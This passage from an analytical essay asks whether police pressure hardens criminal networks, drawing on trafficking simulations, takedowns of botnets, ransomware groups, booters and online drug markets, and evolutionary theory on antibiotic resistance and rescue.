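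If the recruit had joined at the end of the line, through A, the group would have returned to its original shape and scores. The improvement comes entirely from the rule that newcomers attach to popular members. *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025) makes a similar point about the Dutch simulation, where shorter paths are to be expected because the repair rules tend to join people who used to be far apart and keep the network connected.

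So the Dutch result depends on a suitable recruit always being available. That seems reasonable for a common job such as tending plants, but much less so for a specialist role. The result also depends on people being willing to deal with a near-stranger soon after an arrest, when they have most reason to suspect an informer. If fear delayed the search for a replacement by several months, the role would stay unfilled for that time.

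*Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* uses a statistical model to estimate how members of a real street gang formed ties, then simulates the gang's recovery using those patterns. It tests nine kinds of disruption and five recovery scenarios. Removing the most central or highest-ranking members does the most immediate damage, but the network becomes more compact in the long run. This makes the Dutch result more credible, although the patterns came from the gang's existing ties, and people may choose their contacts differently after a wave of arrests.

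The choice of target still matters when a network can recover. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) compares five kinds of targeted removal with random removal, with and without adaptation. Removing people with high betweenness, who lie on many of the shortest paths between others, broke up the network in the fewest steps. Even the best available strategy can work slowly, though, if the network keeps repairing itself.

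More recent models give people distinct roles and let their relationships change when the authorities intervene. University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) reports on a study with the Dutch National Police that used intelligence data on criminal organizations in the Netherlands. Arresting key people, or persuading them to quit, can fragment a network, but the pieces often reorganize into smaller, more specialized groups. These groups resemble those that followed the Medellín and Cali organizations in Colombia. The closely related *The Paradox of Intervention* finds that incomplete disruption can temporarily improve a network's performance. A temporary improvement gives little support to the idea that pressure makes criminals stronger in the long run.

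### Speed of removal against speed of repair

Whether arrests wear a network down depends on how fast it replaces people. Suppose an illegal business can operate only while five roles are filled. The police arrest the person in each role after 12 months on average, and finding a replacement takes one month. Each role is then filled 12 months out of every 13, and all five are filled at once (12/13)^5, or 67%, of the time.

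The business operates 46% of the time if the police work twice as fast, so that each person lasts only six months, or if the police work no faster but replacements take two months to find. The result depends only on the ratio between the speed of arrests and the speed of replacement. A police force that doubles its arrests gains nothing if the business recruits twice as fast, and an agency that makes recruits harder to find can do as much damage as one that makes more arrests.

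The timing of arrests matters too. If the police let the business run for 12 months, then arrested all five people on the same day, and replacements arrived a month later, it would operate 92% of the time. Arrests scattered through the year would do far more damage. But that assumes replacements turn up on their own. If the remaining members have to find them, arresting all five at once ends the business. Chuang and D'Orsogna report a similar proposal to remove a whole terrorist cell at once if the network regenerates after losing individual hubs.

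Networks rely on surviving members to find replacements, which may also explain why Duijn and colleagues favour intervening early, before a network has organized itself for maximum resilience. A young network has fewer people who can find replacements. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015) models police who pursue criminals through a growing hierarchy until they reach someone with a set number of connections. The best number depends on how fast the organization recruits and how large it can become, so the same strategy can work against one network and fail against another.

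Recruitment can also change which targets are best to disrupt. *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking* (2020) calculates which parts of a trafficking network the authorities should disrupt to reduce the flow through it most. Disrupting the lower levels appears to cut the flow sharply if the network is fixed. But when traffickers can recruit outsiders, much of the flow can return, and disrupting the network higher up becomes more effective.

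Networks that break easily may also recover quickly. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* cites comparative research in which networks based on personal contact, such as the Mafia, were more fragile than decentralized or ideological ones but often recovered faster. Assessing such a network the day after a raid would therefore overstate the raid's lasting effect.

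Small operations may do better with different tactics from large ones. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on an online drug market using data on 16,847 exchanges among 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked when the attack was large. When an attack could reach only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more trade.

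### Cocaine routes through Central America

*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates how traffickers and the authorities respond to each other across a map, whereas in the Dutch simulation the criminals rearrange their contacts. The researchers wanted to explain why the area where American forces pursue smugglers grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017. Their model, NarcoLogic, covers Central America from about 2000 to 2014 in 180 monthly steps.

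The model has three kinds of decision-maker. Two competing trafficking organizations choose which places to use. Local transport groups, each fixed in one place, buy cocaine and decide which neighbours to sell it to. A single interdiction force sends its limited resources to the stretches of route where it expects the most success. If a load crosses a patrolled stretch, the force seizes all of it, and the groups at both ends raise their estimate of the risk. The force's capacity grows with the amount it seizes.

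Traffickers earn more when fewer middlemen share the profit, but long direct trips are riskier. Suppose a load earns $100,000 if it goes straight to a northern country and $80,000 if it goes through a middleman, and the middleman's route succeeds 95% of the time. That route then earns $76,000 on average. Ignoring the cost of lost cocaine, the trafficker will choose the direct trip only while he thinks it has more than a 76% chance of success. After a few seizures he may switch to the middleman's route, and the cocaine then starts passing through a new place.

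NarcoLogic reproduces the southward movement of trafficking in these years. Direct trips to the northern countries are the most profitable, so traffickers try them first, then shift to shorter stages further south as they lose loads. When they enter a new area, such as Panama, they concentrate shipments in one or a few places. Seizures there push them to spread out, so each place handles less cocaine even though the total passing through the area stays level or grows.

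Magliocca and colleagues compared the results with a US government database of estimated drug movements in eight areas where the records were complete enough. The predicted volumes were broadly consistent with the estimates, and often numerically close, in all but the Petén in northern Guatemala. The predicted timing also matched the data to a statistically significant degree in five areas, including Costa Rica and Colón in Honduras.

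The modelers also ran a version without the two large organizations, in which local groups made all the decisions. This version sent far too much cocaine through the Petén. Everywhere else, it sent too little or none, or sent it too late. Coordination from the top let traffickers use news of a seizure in one place to choose routes elsewhere. This counts against the view that decentralization always helps a network adapt to pressure.

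The match is weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim, that interdiction caused trafficking to spread so widely, because interdiction operates in both versions of the model, which differ in whether the traffickers coordinate. Magliocca and colleagues also take the total amount of cocaine entering Central America from the database, and it rises throughout the simulation regardless of what the interdiction force does. The model can therefore show seizures pushing cocaine from one place to another, but not whether they reduce the total supply. The simulated traffickers also learn only where to send their loads, and don't develop better boats or new ways of hiding.

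### Checking simulations against real networks

*Dynamics and disruption*, by Diviák, van Nassau and colleagues, is one of the few studies to observe the same covert networks before and after police operations. It covers two Dutch jihadi networks. Police action dismantled one, while the other became more cohesive. In both, people tended to form ties with their contacts' contacts. This resembles the preference for socially close replacements in the cannabis simulation and so supports that repair rule, but a network can follow the rule and still fail to recover.

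The network maps used in these simulations are also incomplete. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) points out that observing covert networks conflicts with how they operate, and that researchers have not looked closely at the resulting biases. Lambiotte (2025) gives the example that surveillance of large organizations such as the Sicilian Mafia often misses critical communications. When police later discover a link they had missed, it can look like adaptation. If two smugglers had always known each other but the police noticed only after arresting their go-between, the files would show a new link, and a researcher might mistake it for a repair to the network.

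A network can also look stronger or weaker depending on the measure. *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* (2026) mentions two common measures, the size of the largest connected group and the average path length. Suppose police break a network of 100 people into 20 fully connected groups of five. The largest group shrinks by 95%, but the average path length, if calculated only within groups, is 1, the best possible score for efficiency. Neither measure covers how much cannabis the 20 groups can grow or how many people they hurt.

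The Dutch and Central American simulations include replacement and learning, but neither has careful groups that multiply and pass their habits on to successors. In the Dutch simulation, the repair rule sets a newcomer's place in the network, regardless of the survivors' habits. Without heritable variation (differences that pass to copies or offspring), neither model can test whether years of arrests select for traffickers who are harder to catch.

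## Malware, botnets and online drug markets after takedowns

Every copy of a malicious program inherits its behavior, a feature that the Dutch and Central American simulations lacked. Defenders have been deleting such programs since the 1980s without eliminating them, and police have spent much of that time pursuing the people who write and run them. Researchers can measure the results more easily than they can with cartels because they can count websites, attacks and infected computers each day.

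Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. A virus attaches itself to other programs and spreads when people copy or run them, while a worm spreads across a network by itself. A botnet is a set of infected computers that an operator controls and might use to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic. In a takedown, the authorities and their partners seize or disable the infrastructure behind malware or an online criminal service.

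A criminal service said to have survived a takedown may only have recovered, doing what it did before at a new address. Or it may have shut down for good while its customers moved to a rival. It has hardened only if the next takedown takes more effort or does less damage. The strong claim that pressure improves an adversary it fails to eliminate needs evidence of hardening.

### From fixed programs to changing ones

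Early viruses made identical copies of themselves, so antivirus companies could recognize each virus by its signature, a characteristic piece of code. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) traces the progression from these programs to "polymorphic" and "metamorphic" viruses, whose copies looked different from one another but still did exactly what their ancestor had done. A defence that recognizes behaviour can therefore catch every copy at once, much as breaking into an encrypted phone service exposed all its users.

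Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that changing its appearance gives a malware copy no reproductive advantage. That seems too strong, since a copy that looks unfamiliar should outlast the others wherever scanners check only signatures. But its own copies will look different again, so they usually inherit only the ability to change appearance, which a person wrote, and not the appearance that escaped detection.

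Human authors supplied nearly all the variation in malware. Attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007, and all the new viruses were human work as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew. But they mention that random damage to one copy of the CIH virus produced a variant that most scanners missed, and that a fault in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of viruses that spread through documents. Such accidents rarely produce anything that works, because nearly all random changes break an ordinary program.

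Malware therefore moved from fixed to changing programs mostly because its authors learned what the scanners caught and wrote something else. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of malware to the sequence of plants that take over an abandoned field. He attributes the changes not only to antivirus software but also to shifts in the computing environment and competition between malicious programs. Viruses that travelled on floppy disks, for example, died out when people stopped using floppy disks.

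Mirai, a worm that infected routers and cameras in 2016, shows how slowly programs diversify when people have to adapt them. Michael Bailey, a computer scientist who studied Mirai, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that it ran on several kinds of chip, but somebody had to adapt it to each new one, a job he was discussing whether AI could take over. Mirai's creator published its code, and others have been modifying it ever since. In March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities disrupted four botnets that were built on variants of Mirai and had infected more than 3 million devices, according to Pplware's *Europol ajudou EUA a desmantelar botnets*.

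Malware authors also changed how botnets receive orders. Many early botnets relied on a central server, and seizing it stopped the infected computers from receiving orders. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected computers pass orders to one another. Sality began in 2003 as a virus, and its operator later turned it into two separate peer-to-peer networks. Europol explains in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) that this design leaves no central point to shut down.

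Sality's copies still shared a design weakness. Each infected computer kept a list of well-connected machines in the network and checked every 40 minutes whether they were online. According to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026), the American security company CrowdStrike replaced the entries on these lists with its own machines. On 31 August 2026 the operator lost contact with every infected computer still under his control.

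CrowdStrike presented the Sality operation as evidence that peer-to-peer botnets can be beaten, although police had already broken up another one, GameOver Zeus, in 2014. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that a CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the company's most complex botnet takeover. Distributed command makes a takedown more difficult, so it counts as hardening. It is less clear how much earlier takedowns led operators to adopt it, since an operator could see the danger of relying on a single server without losing one.

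### Emotet, CryptoLocker and LockBit

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021 police in several countries seized its infrastructure. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reported that Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. That April, the police used the seized servers to remove Emotet from the computers that were still infected.

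Emotet came back in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on computers it already controlled. By the following March, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines. That count covers a different period from the one made before the takedown, but the new Emotet was clearly much smaller. It was active in bursts with long breaks and had largely gone quiet by the middle of 2023. The takedown kept Emotet offline for about ten months, and the botnet then recovered only partially, with help it depended on from another criminal group.

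The attack on GameOver Zeus in 2014 had a more lasting effect. The botnet was one of the main channels for CryptoLocker, ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) describes both as finished. Investigators also found a database of about 500,000 victims, which let them set up a website where people could recover their files without paying.

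Other ransomware soon multiplied anyway. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* describes something close to evolutionary pressure, in which a slightly better strategy earns a great deal of money and other criminals quickly copy it. In this account, ransomware spreads because it extracts more money from victims. Police action may have played little part, and the most profitable strain is not necessarily the hardest to take down.

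The developers of LockBit, the most widely used ransomware of 2022, leased it to affiliates, who broke into companies and shared the proceeds with them. In February 2024, agencies from 12 countries seized LockBit's infrastructure and gained access to its internal systems. LockBit reopened within days and remained active all year, but its revenue fell by almost 80%, according to figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis cited in *Inside LockBit* (2025).

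Many affiliates moved to rivals such as RansomHub. Around the same time, ALPHV, another leading group, closed down after keeping an affiliate's share of a $22 million ransom. Chainalysis estimated that total ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, even though the gangs' websites listed more victims than before. This suggests that migration did not fully replace the lost business, although better backups and a growing refusal to pay probably explain part of the drop.

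LockBit's program would also stay in circulation if everyone in the gang were arrested. Someone leaked the kit for building one version, LockBit Black, in 2022, so criminals with no link to the gang can use it. In June 2026 researchers reported an infection that ended with this version, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026).

### Sellers of denial-of-service attacks

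A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month to people with little technical skill, including teenagers who want to disrupt online exams or beat an opponent in a game.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic, and one booter quickly resumed business at a new address. *Booting the Booters* (Collier and colleagues, 2019) also found that attacks fell for some weeks before recovering. Large booters that the FBI had missed took over much of the business, so customers mostly switched providers.

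Collier and colleagues found a longer effect from a much cheaper measure. For about six months, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped.

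A larger campaign began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. A second wave hit 11 booters in May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using four sets of attack records. For each set, they built a regression model that predicts the number of attacks from the trend and the time of year, then estimates how much the takedown changed that number. In the first set, the estimate for the first wave is −0.4991, so attacks were at 61% of the expected level (e^(−0.4991) ≈ 0.61).

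The table converts their estimates into percentages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change, and the middle column gives the same estimate for a Christmas with no takedown.

| Source of attack records | First wave, December 2022 | Christmas 2021 | Second wave, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (academic sensors) | −39%* | −37%* | +27% |
| AmpPot (academic sensors) | −43%* | +24% | −33% |
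| NETSCOUT (customer alerts, type of attack typical of booters) | −16%* | −18%* | +3% |
| Booters' own figures | −13%* | −9% | 0% |

All four sources show that attacks fell after the first wave, but in two of them, Hopscotch and NETSCOUT, attacks had fallen by about as much at Christmas a year earlier. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. The effect lasted six weeks at most, and the second wave had no clear effect.

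Selection may explain why the booters seemed to harden between the two waves. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 did, but nine of them had already come back once. The operators most likely to give up had done so in the winter, and at least two of them tried to sell their code or looked for freelance work. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, the rate of return could rise without any operator becoming more determined.

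The booters also showed slight signs of learning. After registering a new address, the nine repeat targets took a median of one hour to get a working site online, compared with eight hours for the booters that returned after the first wave. But their median time from seizure to return was 27 hours, up from 19 hours in the first wave, because they took longer to register the address. The share of seized addresses registered with American companies also fell from 88% to 69%, which would make further seizures slightly harder for the FBI. With so few booters, any of these differences could be due to chance.

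The revived booters lost most of their customers, and visits to their new addresses were 80–90% below earlier levels. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of takedowns, and new small booters opened. The total number of attacks recovered, even though most of the businesses the FBI had seized did not.

Customers adapted less than sellers did. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through services that hide a visitor's location, and some customers' programs kept sending attack requests to defunct websites for months. Private companies, by contrast, had changed the trade permanently. After the largest hacking forum banned booter advertisements in 2016, sellers scattered to separate chat channels, and after PayPal closed their accounts in 2017, they switched to cryptocurrency. These changes made sellers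 harder to reach, but Vu and colleagues note that the PayPal closures also caused large losses of revenue.

### Closures of online drug markets

Drug dealers on the dark web sell through websites that hide where their servers are. Buyers can't meet the seller, so they rely on reviews from earlier customers. A dealer who loses his market can open an account on another within hours, but he needs some way to take his reputation with him.

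In November 2014 police closed several online drug markets at once in Operation Onymous. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (2017), found that many dealers retired soon afterwards, but that the effect on the trade was limited in time and scope. Prices did not rise, as they could have if the closures had made drugs scarce online, so other dealers had probably replaced the lost supply.

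In 2017 the authorities tried to exploit this migration. Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa and ran it for about a month, collecting its users' details. During that time American agencies closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, and many of its users moved to Hansa. The Dutch police then closed Hansa and announced what they had done. The combined action became known as Operation Bayonet.

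In *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh followed dealers who moved from AlphaBay and Hansa to a third market. Dealers from AlphaBay tended to keep their old names, while those from Hansa more often changed their names or encryption keys, presumably because they assumed that the police knew the old ones. Changing identity was a sensible countermeasure, but it meant starting again without reviews, so these dealers, like the small Colombian groups, gave up some business for safety.

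The largest closure since then had a bigger effect on revenue. German police shut Hydra, a Russian-language market, in April 2022. Chainalysis estimated that dark web markets, including shops selling stolen data, took in about $1.5 billion that year, down from $3.1 billion in 2021. Hydra had held most of the trade, so its rivals couldn't absorb the business quickly, though they recovered part of it later. A market that dominates its trade gives the police one very valuable target, as the Medellín and Cali organizations did.

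### Takedowns in 2026

Tycoon2FA is a service that helps criminals steal logins through fake Microsoft and Google pages. By mid-2025 it accounted for 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft was blocking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tycoon2FA Phishing Service Resumes Activity Post-Takedown*. In early March 2026 Europol and Microsoft announced that they had seized 330 of its web addresses. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that its daily activity dropped to 25% of the earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then returned to normal.

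The service recovered without hardening. According to SecurityWeek, CrowdStrike found that the service's methods had not changed after the takedown. Its operators had little reason to change them if losing 330 addresses interrupted their business for only a few days. CrowdStrike counts only the activity its own systems detect, so it might have missed a shift to other victims or better-hidden methods. But the activity it did detect returned to its earlier level.

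Operation Endgame, a European-led campaign against malware that gives ransomware gangs access to victims' computers, has run since 2024. It disabled more than 100 servers in its first wave, about 300 in its second in 2025, and 326 in the June 2026 wave, according to Centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně*. These numbers mainly measure police effort. They could rise because criminals are rebuilding faster or because investigators have improved.

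The password-stealing program StealC was a main target of an operation in June 2026. Five months later the police took another 102 StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). StealC's operators had either rebuilt or kept servers that the June operation missed. But they had not made the program especially secure. Before the June operation, researchers had found a flaw in its control panel and used it against the operators. StealC also shared infrastructure with Amadey, a separate criminal group's program, so Microsoft could pursue both together.

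### Infections that last through neglect

Some malware has lasted for years without adapting. The clearest example is Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Defenders soon took control of the addresses it used to receive orders, and its creators abandoned it. Hadi Asghari and colleagues, in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. National programmes to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

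Nobody was improving or defending Conficker, so its survival can't be evidence of learning. Selection occurred among the infected computers. Careful owners cleaned or replaced their machines early, so the rate of clean-up would have fallen over the years without any change in the worm.

Sality lasted so long partly because of the same neglect. It infected ordinary program files, so it kept spreading as people copied them, and CrowdStrike says in TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* that it needed no active effort from its operator. At its peak Sality gave the operator access to as many as a million machines, but by August 2026 only a little over 15,000 were still connected, a drop of about 98% before the operation that finally cut it off.

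Sality was also a poor target for an expensive investigation. CrowdStrike estimates that its operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency over about eight years, or roughly $19,000 a year, though he may have had other income. The police didn't name or arrest him, and he may be able to rebuild. If defenders had more urgent things to do, a botnet's age is weak evidence of its quality.

### Escalation, stalemate or decline

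Most of the services that police targeted suffered measurable damage. Emotet came back smaller, LockBit lost most of its income, and nearly half the booters in the first wave never returned. Tycoon2FA is the clearest exception, since it was disrupted for only a few days. The outcome for the markets as a whole was closer to a stalemate. Booter attacks recovered within six weeks and online drug dealers found new places to sell, although ransom payments fell for longer.

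The largest denial-of-service attacks have grown nearly 30-fold, from about 1.1 terabits a second by a Mirai botnet in 2016 to 31.4 by a botnet built from Mirai variants in November 2025. This growth could have happened without police pressure, because there are now far more badly secured devices, with faster connections. Attackers can use more of these devices to launch larger attacks without making their botnets harder to take down.

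There is less evidence for hardening. The best example is peer-to-peer command, followed by the sellers who moved to cryptocurrency and the few booters that left American registrars. Operators who were still free made these changes. The police announced no arrests in the Sality operation or in the June 2026 wave of Endgame, so the people who knew how the old system had failed were free to design the next one.

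Like police files on traffickers, these counts include only what has been detected, so a shift to undetected malware would look like a decline. Defenders sometimes discover old infections they had missed, but they will find the best-hidden programs last.

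## What evolutionary theory says about incomplete control

Critics who think enforcement makes criminals more capable often compare it to the overuse of antibiotics. Bacteria do become harder to kill when a drug leaves some of them alive. Biologists can observe and measure this in repeated experiments, which nobody can run on cartels. But their research also shows that sparing some bacteria can delay resistance, which the critics usually leave out.

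### How a drug spreads resistance

Suppose an infection contains a million bacteria, and 100 of them carry a mutation that protects them from a certain drug. They pass the mutation on when they divide, so the population has heritable variation. The mutants stay rare before treatment because resistance often slows their growth, and because the ordinary bacteria use up food and provoke an immune response that attacks both kinds.

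A dose of the drug then kills 99.9% of the ordinary bacteria and none of the mutants, leaving about 1,000 ordinary bacteria and 100 mutants. The mutants' share has risen from 0.01% to about 9%, although their number hasn't changed. If the patient stops taking the drug and both kinds grow back at the same rate, the infection returns to a million bacteria, about 90,000 of them mutants. If the patient continues, the ordinary bacteria keep dying and no longer compete with the mutants for food. The mutants double each generation and pass a million after 14 generations, and the drug no longer works.

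Biologists use the term "competitive release" for this growth after rivals are removed. It did not occur among the 100 trafficking groups in the opening section, where the careful groups grew equally fast whether or not the careless ones survived. Something similar did happen among sellers of denial-of-service attacks in 2018, when large booters that the FBI had missed took over much of the business. Militant groups may not hold one another back. Price found that groups with rivals were less likely to end, so removing the rivals might leave a surviving group worse off.

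### Bacteria on a giant plate

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed resistance evolving on a dish 120 by 60 centimetres. They divided the dish into bands, with more antibiotic towards the middle, and released *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in the drug-free bands at the edges. When the antibiotic was trimethoprim, the other bands held 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the concentration that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing. The bacteria spread to the edge of the first band where they couldn't grow and stayed there until a mutant appeared that could grow in it. Its descendants then spread as far as the next band, and the process repeated.

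The bacteria took 10 days to adapt to the strongest trimethoprim band. With ciprofloxacin, another antibiotic, the bands ran from 20 to 20,000 times the concentration that normally stops the bacteria, and they took 12 days. Samples from the strongest trimethoprim band could withstand 10,000 times as much of the drug as their ancestors, and samples from the strongest ciprofloxacin band could withstand 100,000 times as much. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a similar experiment with a third antibiotic, in which the bacteria reached the strongest band within nine days.

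Bacteria that had to go straight from no drug to the highest dose failed to adapt. A single band of intermediate dose let them adapt, unless that dose was too strong. Partly resistant mutants could multiply in the intermediate band, and as their numbers grew, a second mutation became more likely. The nearest equivalent in enforcement would be a police force that improves its methods slowly enough for traffickers to adjust to each change.

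Some mutant bacteria behind the advancing front could withstand more of the drug than those at the front, but their relatives blocked their way. When Baym and colleagues moved three of these mutants ahead of the front, the mutants grew where the bacteria at the front could not. So even under very strong selection, position can matter more than resistance.

The bacteria on the plate also always had drug-free territory behind them, so they were never close to extinction and could survive at each boundary until a suitable mutant appeared. A hunted population may lack such a refuge.

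### The odds of evolutionary rescue

A shrinking population has only a limited time to adapt. Evolutionary rescue occurs if a resistant variant arises and spreads before the population dies out. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, give its approximate probability, and Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, restate it in a more general form. For a population with no resistant members at the start, it is

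P = 1 − e^(−2*g* × *N* × *u* / *r*)

Here *N* is the starting population, *u* is the mutation rate, *r* is the share of the population lost each generation, and *g* is how fast resistant mutants grow under treatment.

A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 10% a generation has 9,000 members in the second generation, 8,100 in the third and so on, for a total of 100,000 (*N*/*r*) before it dies out. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, it should produce one resistant mutant on average. Most new mutants leave no lasting descendants, because a line that starts with one individual can easily die out by chance. If the mutants' numbers tend to grow by 5% a generation, each mutant has about a 10% chance (2*g*) of founding a line that lasts. The expected number of lasting lines is therefore 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

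| Starting population of 10,000 | Individuals in all | Expected mutants | Expected lasting lines | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines 10% a generation | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Declines 50% a generation | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stays level for 100 generations | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 63% |

The last row isn't strictly a rescue, because the population is not declining. It uses the same reasoning but replaces *N*/*r* with *N* × 100.

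Holding a population steady is by far the most likely of these policies to produce resistance, and the chance keeps growing over time, reaching 95% after 300 generations. This is the best theoretical support for the worry that sustained pressure hardens its target. But population size matters as much as time. If the treatment held the population at 1,000 instead of 10,000, the chance of resistance over 100 generations would be 9.5%, the same as for the larger population in slow decline.

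These percentages are rough, especially for fast declines. In Tanaka and Wahl's simulations, only new offspring can mutate, so the starting generation produces no mutants. Counting mutants this way lowers the chance for the 50% decline from 2% to about 1%.

The formula also assumes that conditions worsen suddenly and then stay the same, that one mutation is enough for survival, that nobody joins from outside, and that mutants don't compete with one another. The table further assumes that harsher treatment doesn't slow the mutants down. Trafficking networks violate at least two of these assumptions, because recruits keep arriving and the police keep changing their methods.

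A fast decline does much less to prevent rescue if resistance is already present. Suppose ten of the 10,000 are resistant at the start, each with the same 10% chance of founding a lasting line. The chance of rescue is 67% if the population declines by 10% a generation and 64% if it declines by 50%. Orr and Unckless find that existing variants matter more than new ones when their share of the starting population exceeds *u*/*r*. By the same logic, police who move fast may stop traffickers from inventing a countermeasure, but speed helps little against traffickers who already have one.

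A population that will recover also seems to be dying out for a long time. Suppose one of the 10,000 is resistant at the start, the rest decline by 10% a generation, and the resistant line survives. By Orr and Unckless's method, the population shrinks for about 50 generations, to about 190 on average, before it starts to grow. Anyone who looked only at its size would see a 98% drop and think the treatment had nearly succeeded.

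Laboratory results broadly support the theory. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, larger bacterial populations and more genetically varied ones were more likely to survive an otherwise lethal antibiotic. The populations that survived followed the same path of decline and recovery.

### Whether a stronger dose is safer

The rescue formula favours suppressing a population as hard as possible, but it leaves out competitive release. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) includes both effects of a higher dose. Fewer ordinary microbes survive to produce mutants, but any mutant that does appear has fewer competitors, so it is more likely to multiply.

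In Day and Read's analysis, resistance is most likely to emerge at intermediate doses, because ordinary microbes crowd out resistant mutants at very low doses and nothing grows at extremely high ones. Doctors have to stay between the smallest dose that works and the largest the patient can tolerate. Day and Read conclude that the best dose for limiting resistance is at one end of this range, but it could be either end.

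They illustrate this by simulating an infection twice, changing only how much drug it takes to stop the resistant strain. The highest tolerable dose was best if it could suppress that strain; otherwise, the lowest effective dose was best. In that second case, resistant mutants appeared more often at the low dose than at the high dose, but their outbreaks usually stayed too small to cause illness. Outbreaks at the high dose were rare but very large.

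In that simulation, the patient's immune system could clear the infection, so the low dose only had to limit the illness in the meantime. Light enforcement would similarly need something else that could eliminate its target. In Iraq, the Sunni tribes that turned against al-Qaeda may have filled that role, though the United States was not using light pressure at the time.

Day and Read report that experiments have repeatedly found the intermediate peak, at doses that vary widely between drugs and microbes, so neither "hit hard" nor "go easy" is a safe general rule. Strong treatment can also affect organisms it isn't aimed at. In one study they cite, treating rats aggressively for pneumonia selected for resistant gut bacteria, while a lower dose treated the lungs just as well with less selection for resistance in the gut.

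### What resistance costs

Many of the resistant bacteria on Baym's plate grew poorly. A trait that helps under treatment is often a handicap without it, as giving up telephones is for a gang that no longer needs the secrecy. Easing the pressure can therefore undo some of the selection. If half of a population is resistant and resistant members leave 5% fewer offspring once treatment stops, their share falls to about 7% after 50 generations.

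But the slower growth that comes with resistance may not last. Further mutations restored normal growth in many of the resistant bacteria, and Baym and colleagues counted more than 500 such cases in a single run with ciprofloxacin. Some of these mutants had also become more resistant. Once a resistant strain grows as fast as an ordinary one, it no longer declines when the treatment stops.

### Containing what a treatment cannot eliminate

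If a drug can't eliminate an infection or tumour, a doctor could use just enough of it to keep the patient well, and let the remaining sensitive cells compete with the resistant ones. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, compare this policy, which they call containment, with killing the sensitive cells as fast as possible. Sensitive cells slow the growth of resistant ones by competing with them, but they also add to their number by mutating. The two effects balance at a certain number of resistant cells. If resistance has no cost, that number is

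threshold = *q* × (*K* − *B*)

Here *K* is the number of cells at which crowding stops reproduction, *B* is the number the patient can tolerate, and *q* is the share of sensitive cells' offspring that are resistant. If *K* is a billion, *B* is 500 million and *q* is one in a million, the threshold is 500 resistant cells.

Containment outlasts aggressive treatment if the patient starts with more resistant cells than the threshold. If the patient starts with fewer, either policy may last longer, and containment always fails sooner if the patient can't tolerate as many cells as the threshold. In the most favourable cases that Hansen and colleagues calculate, containment lasts more than 2.5 times as long as aggressive treatment. *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria* reports that maintaining a larger population of drug-sensitive bacteria held back resistant ones in laboratory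 cultures, but these experiments didn't include an immune system or a patient who could be harmed.

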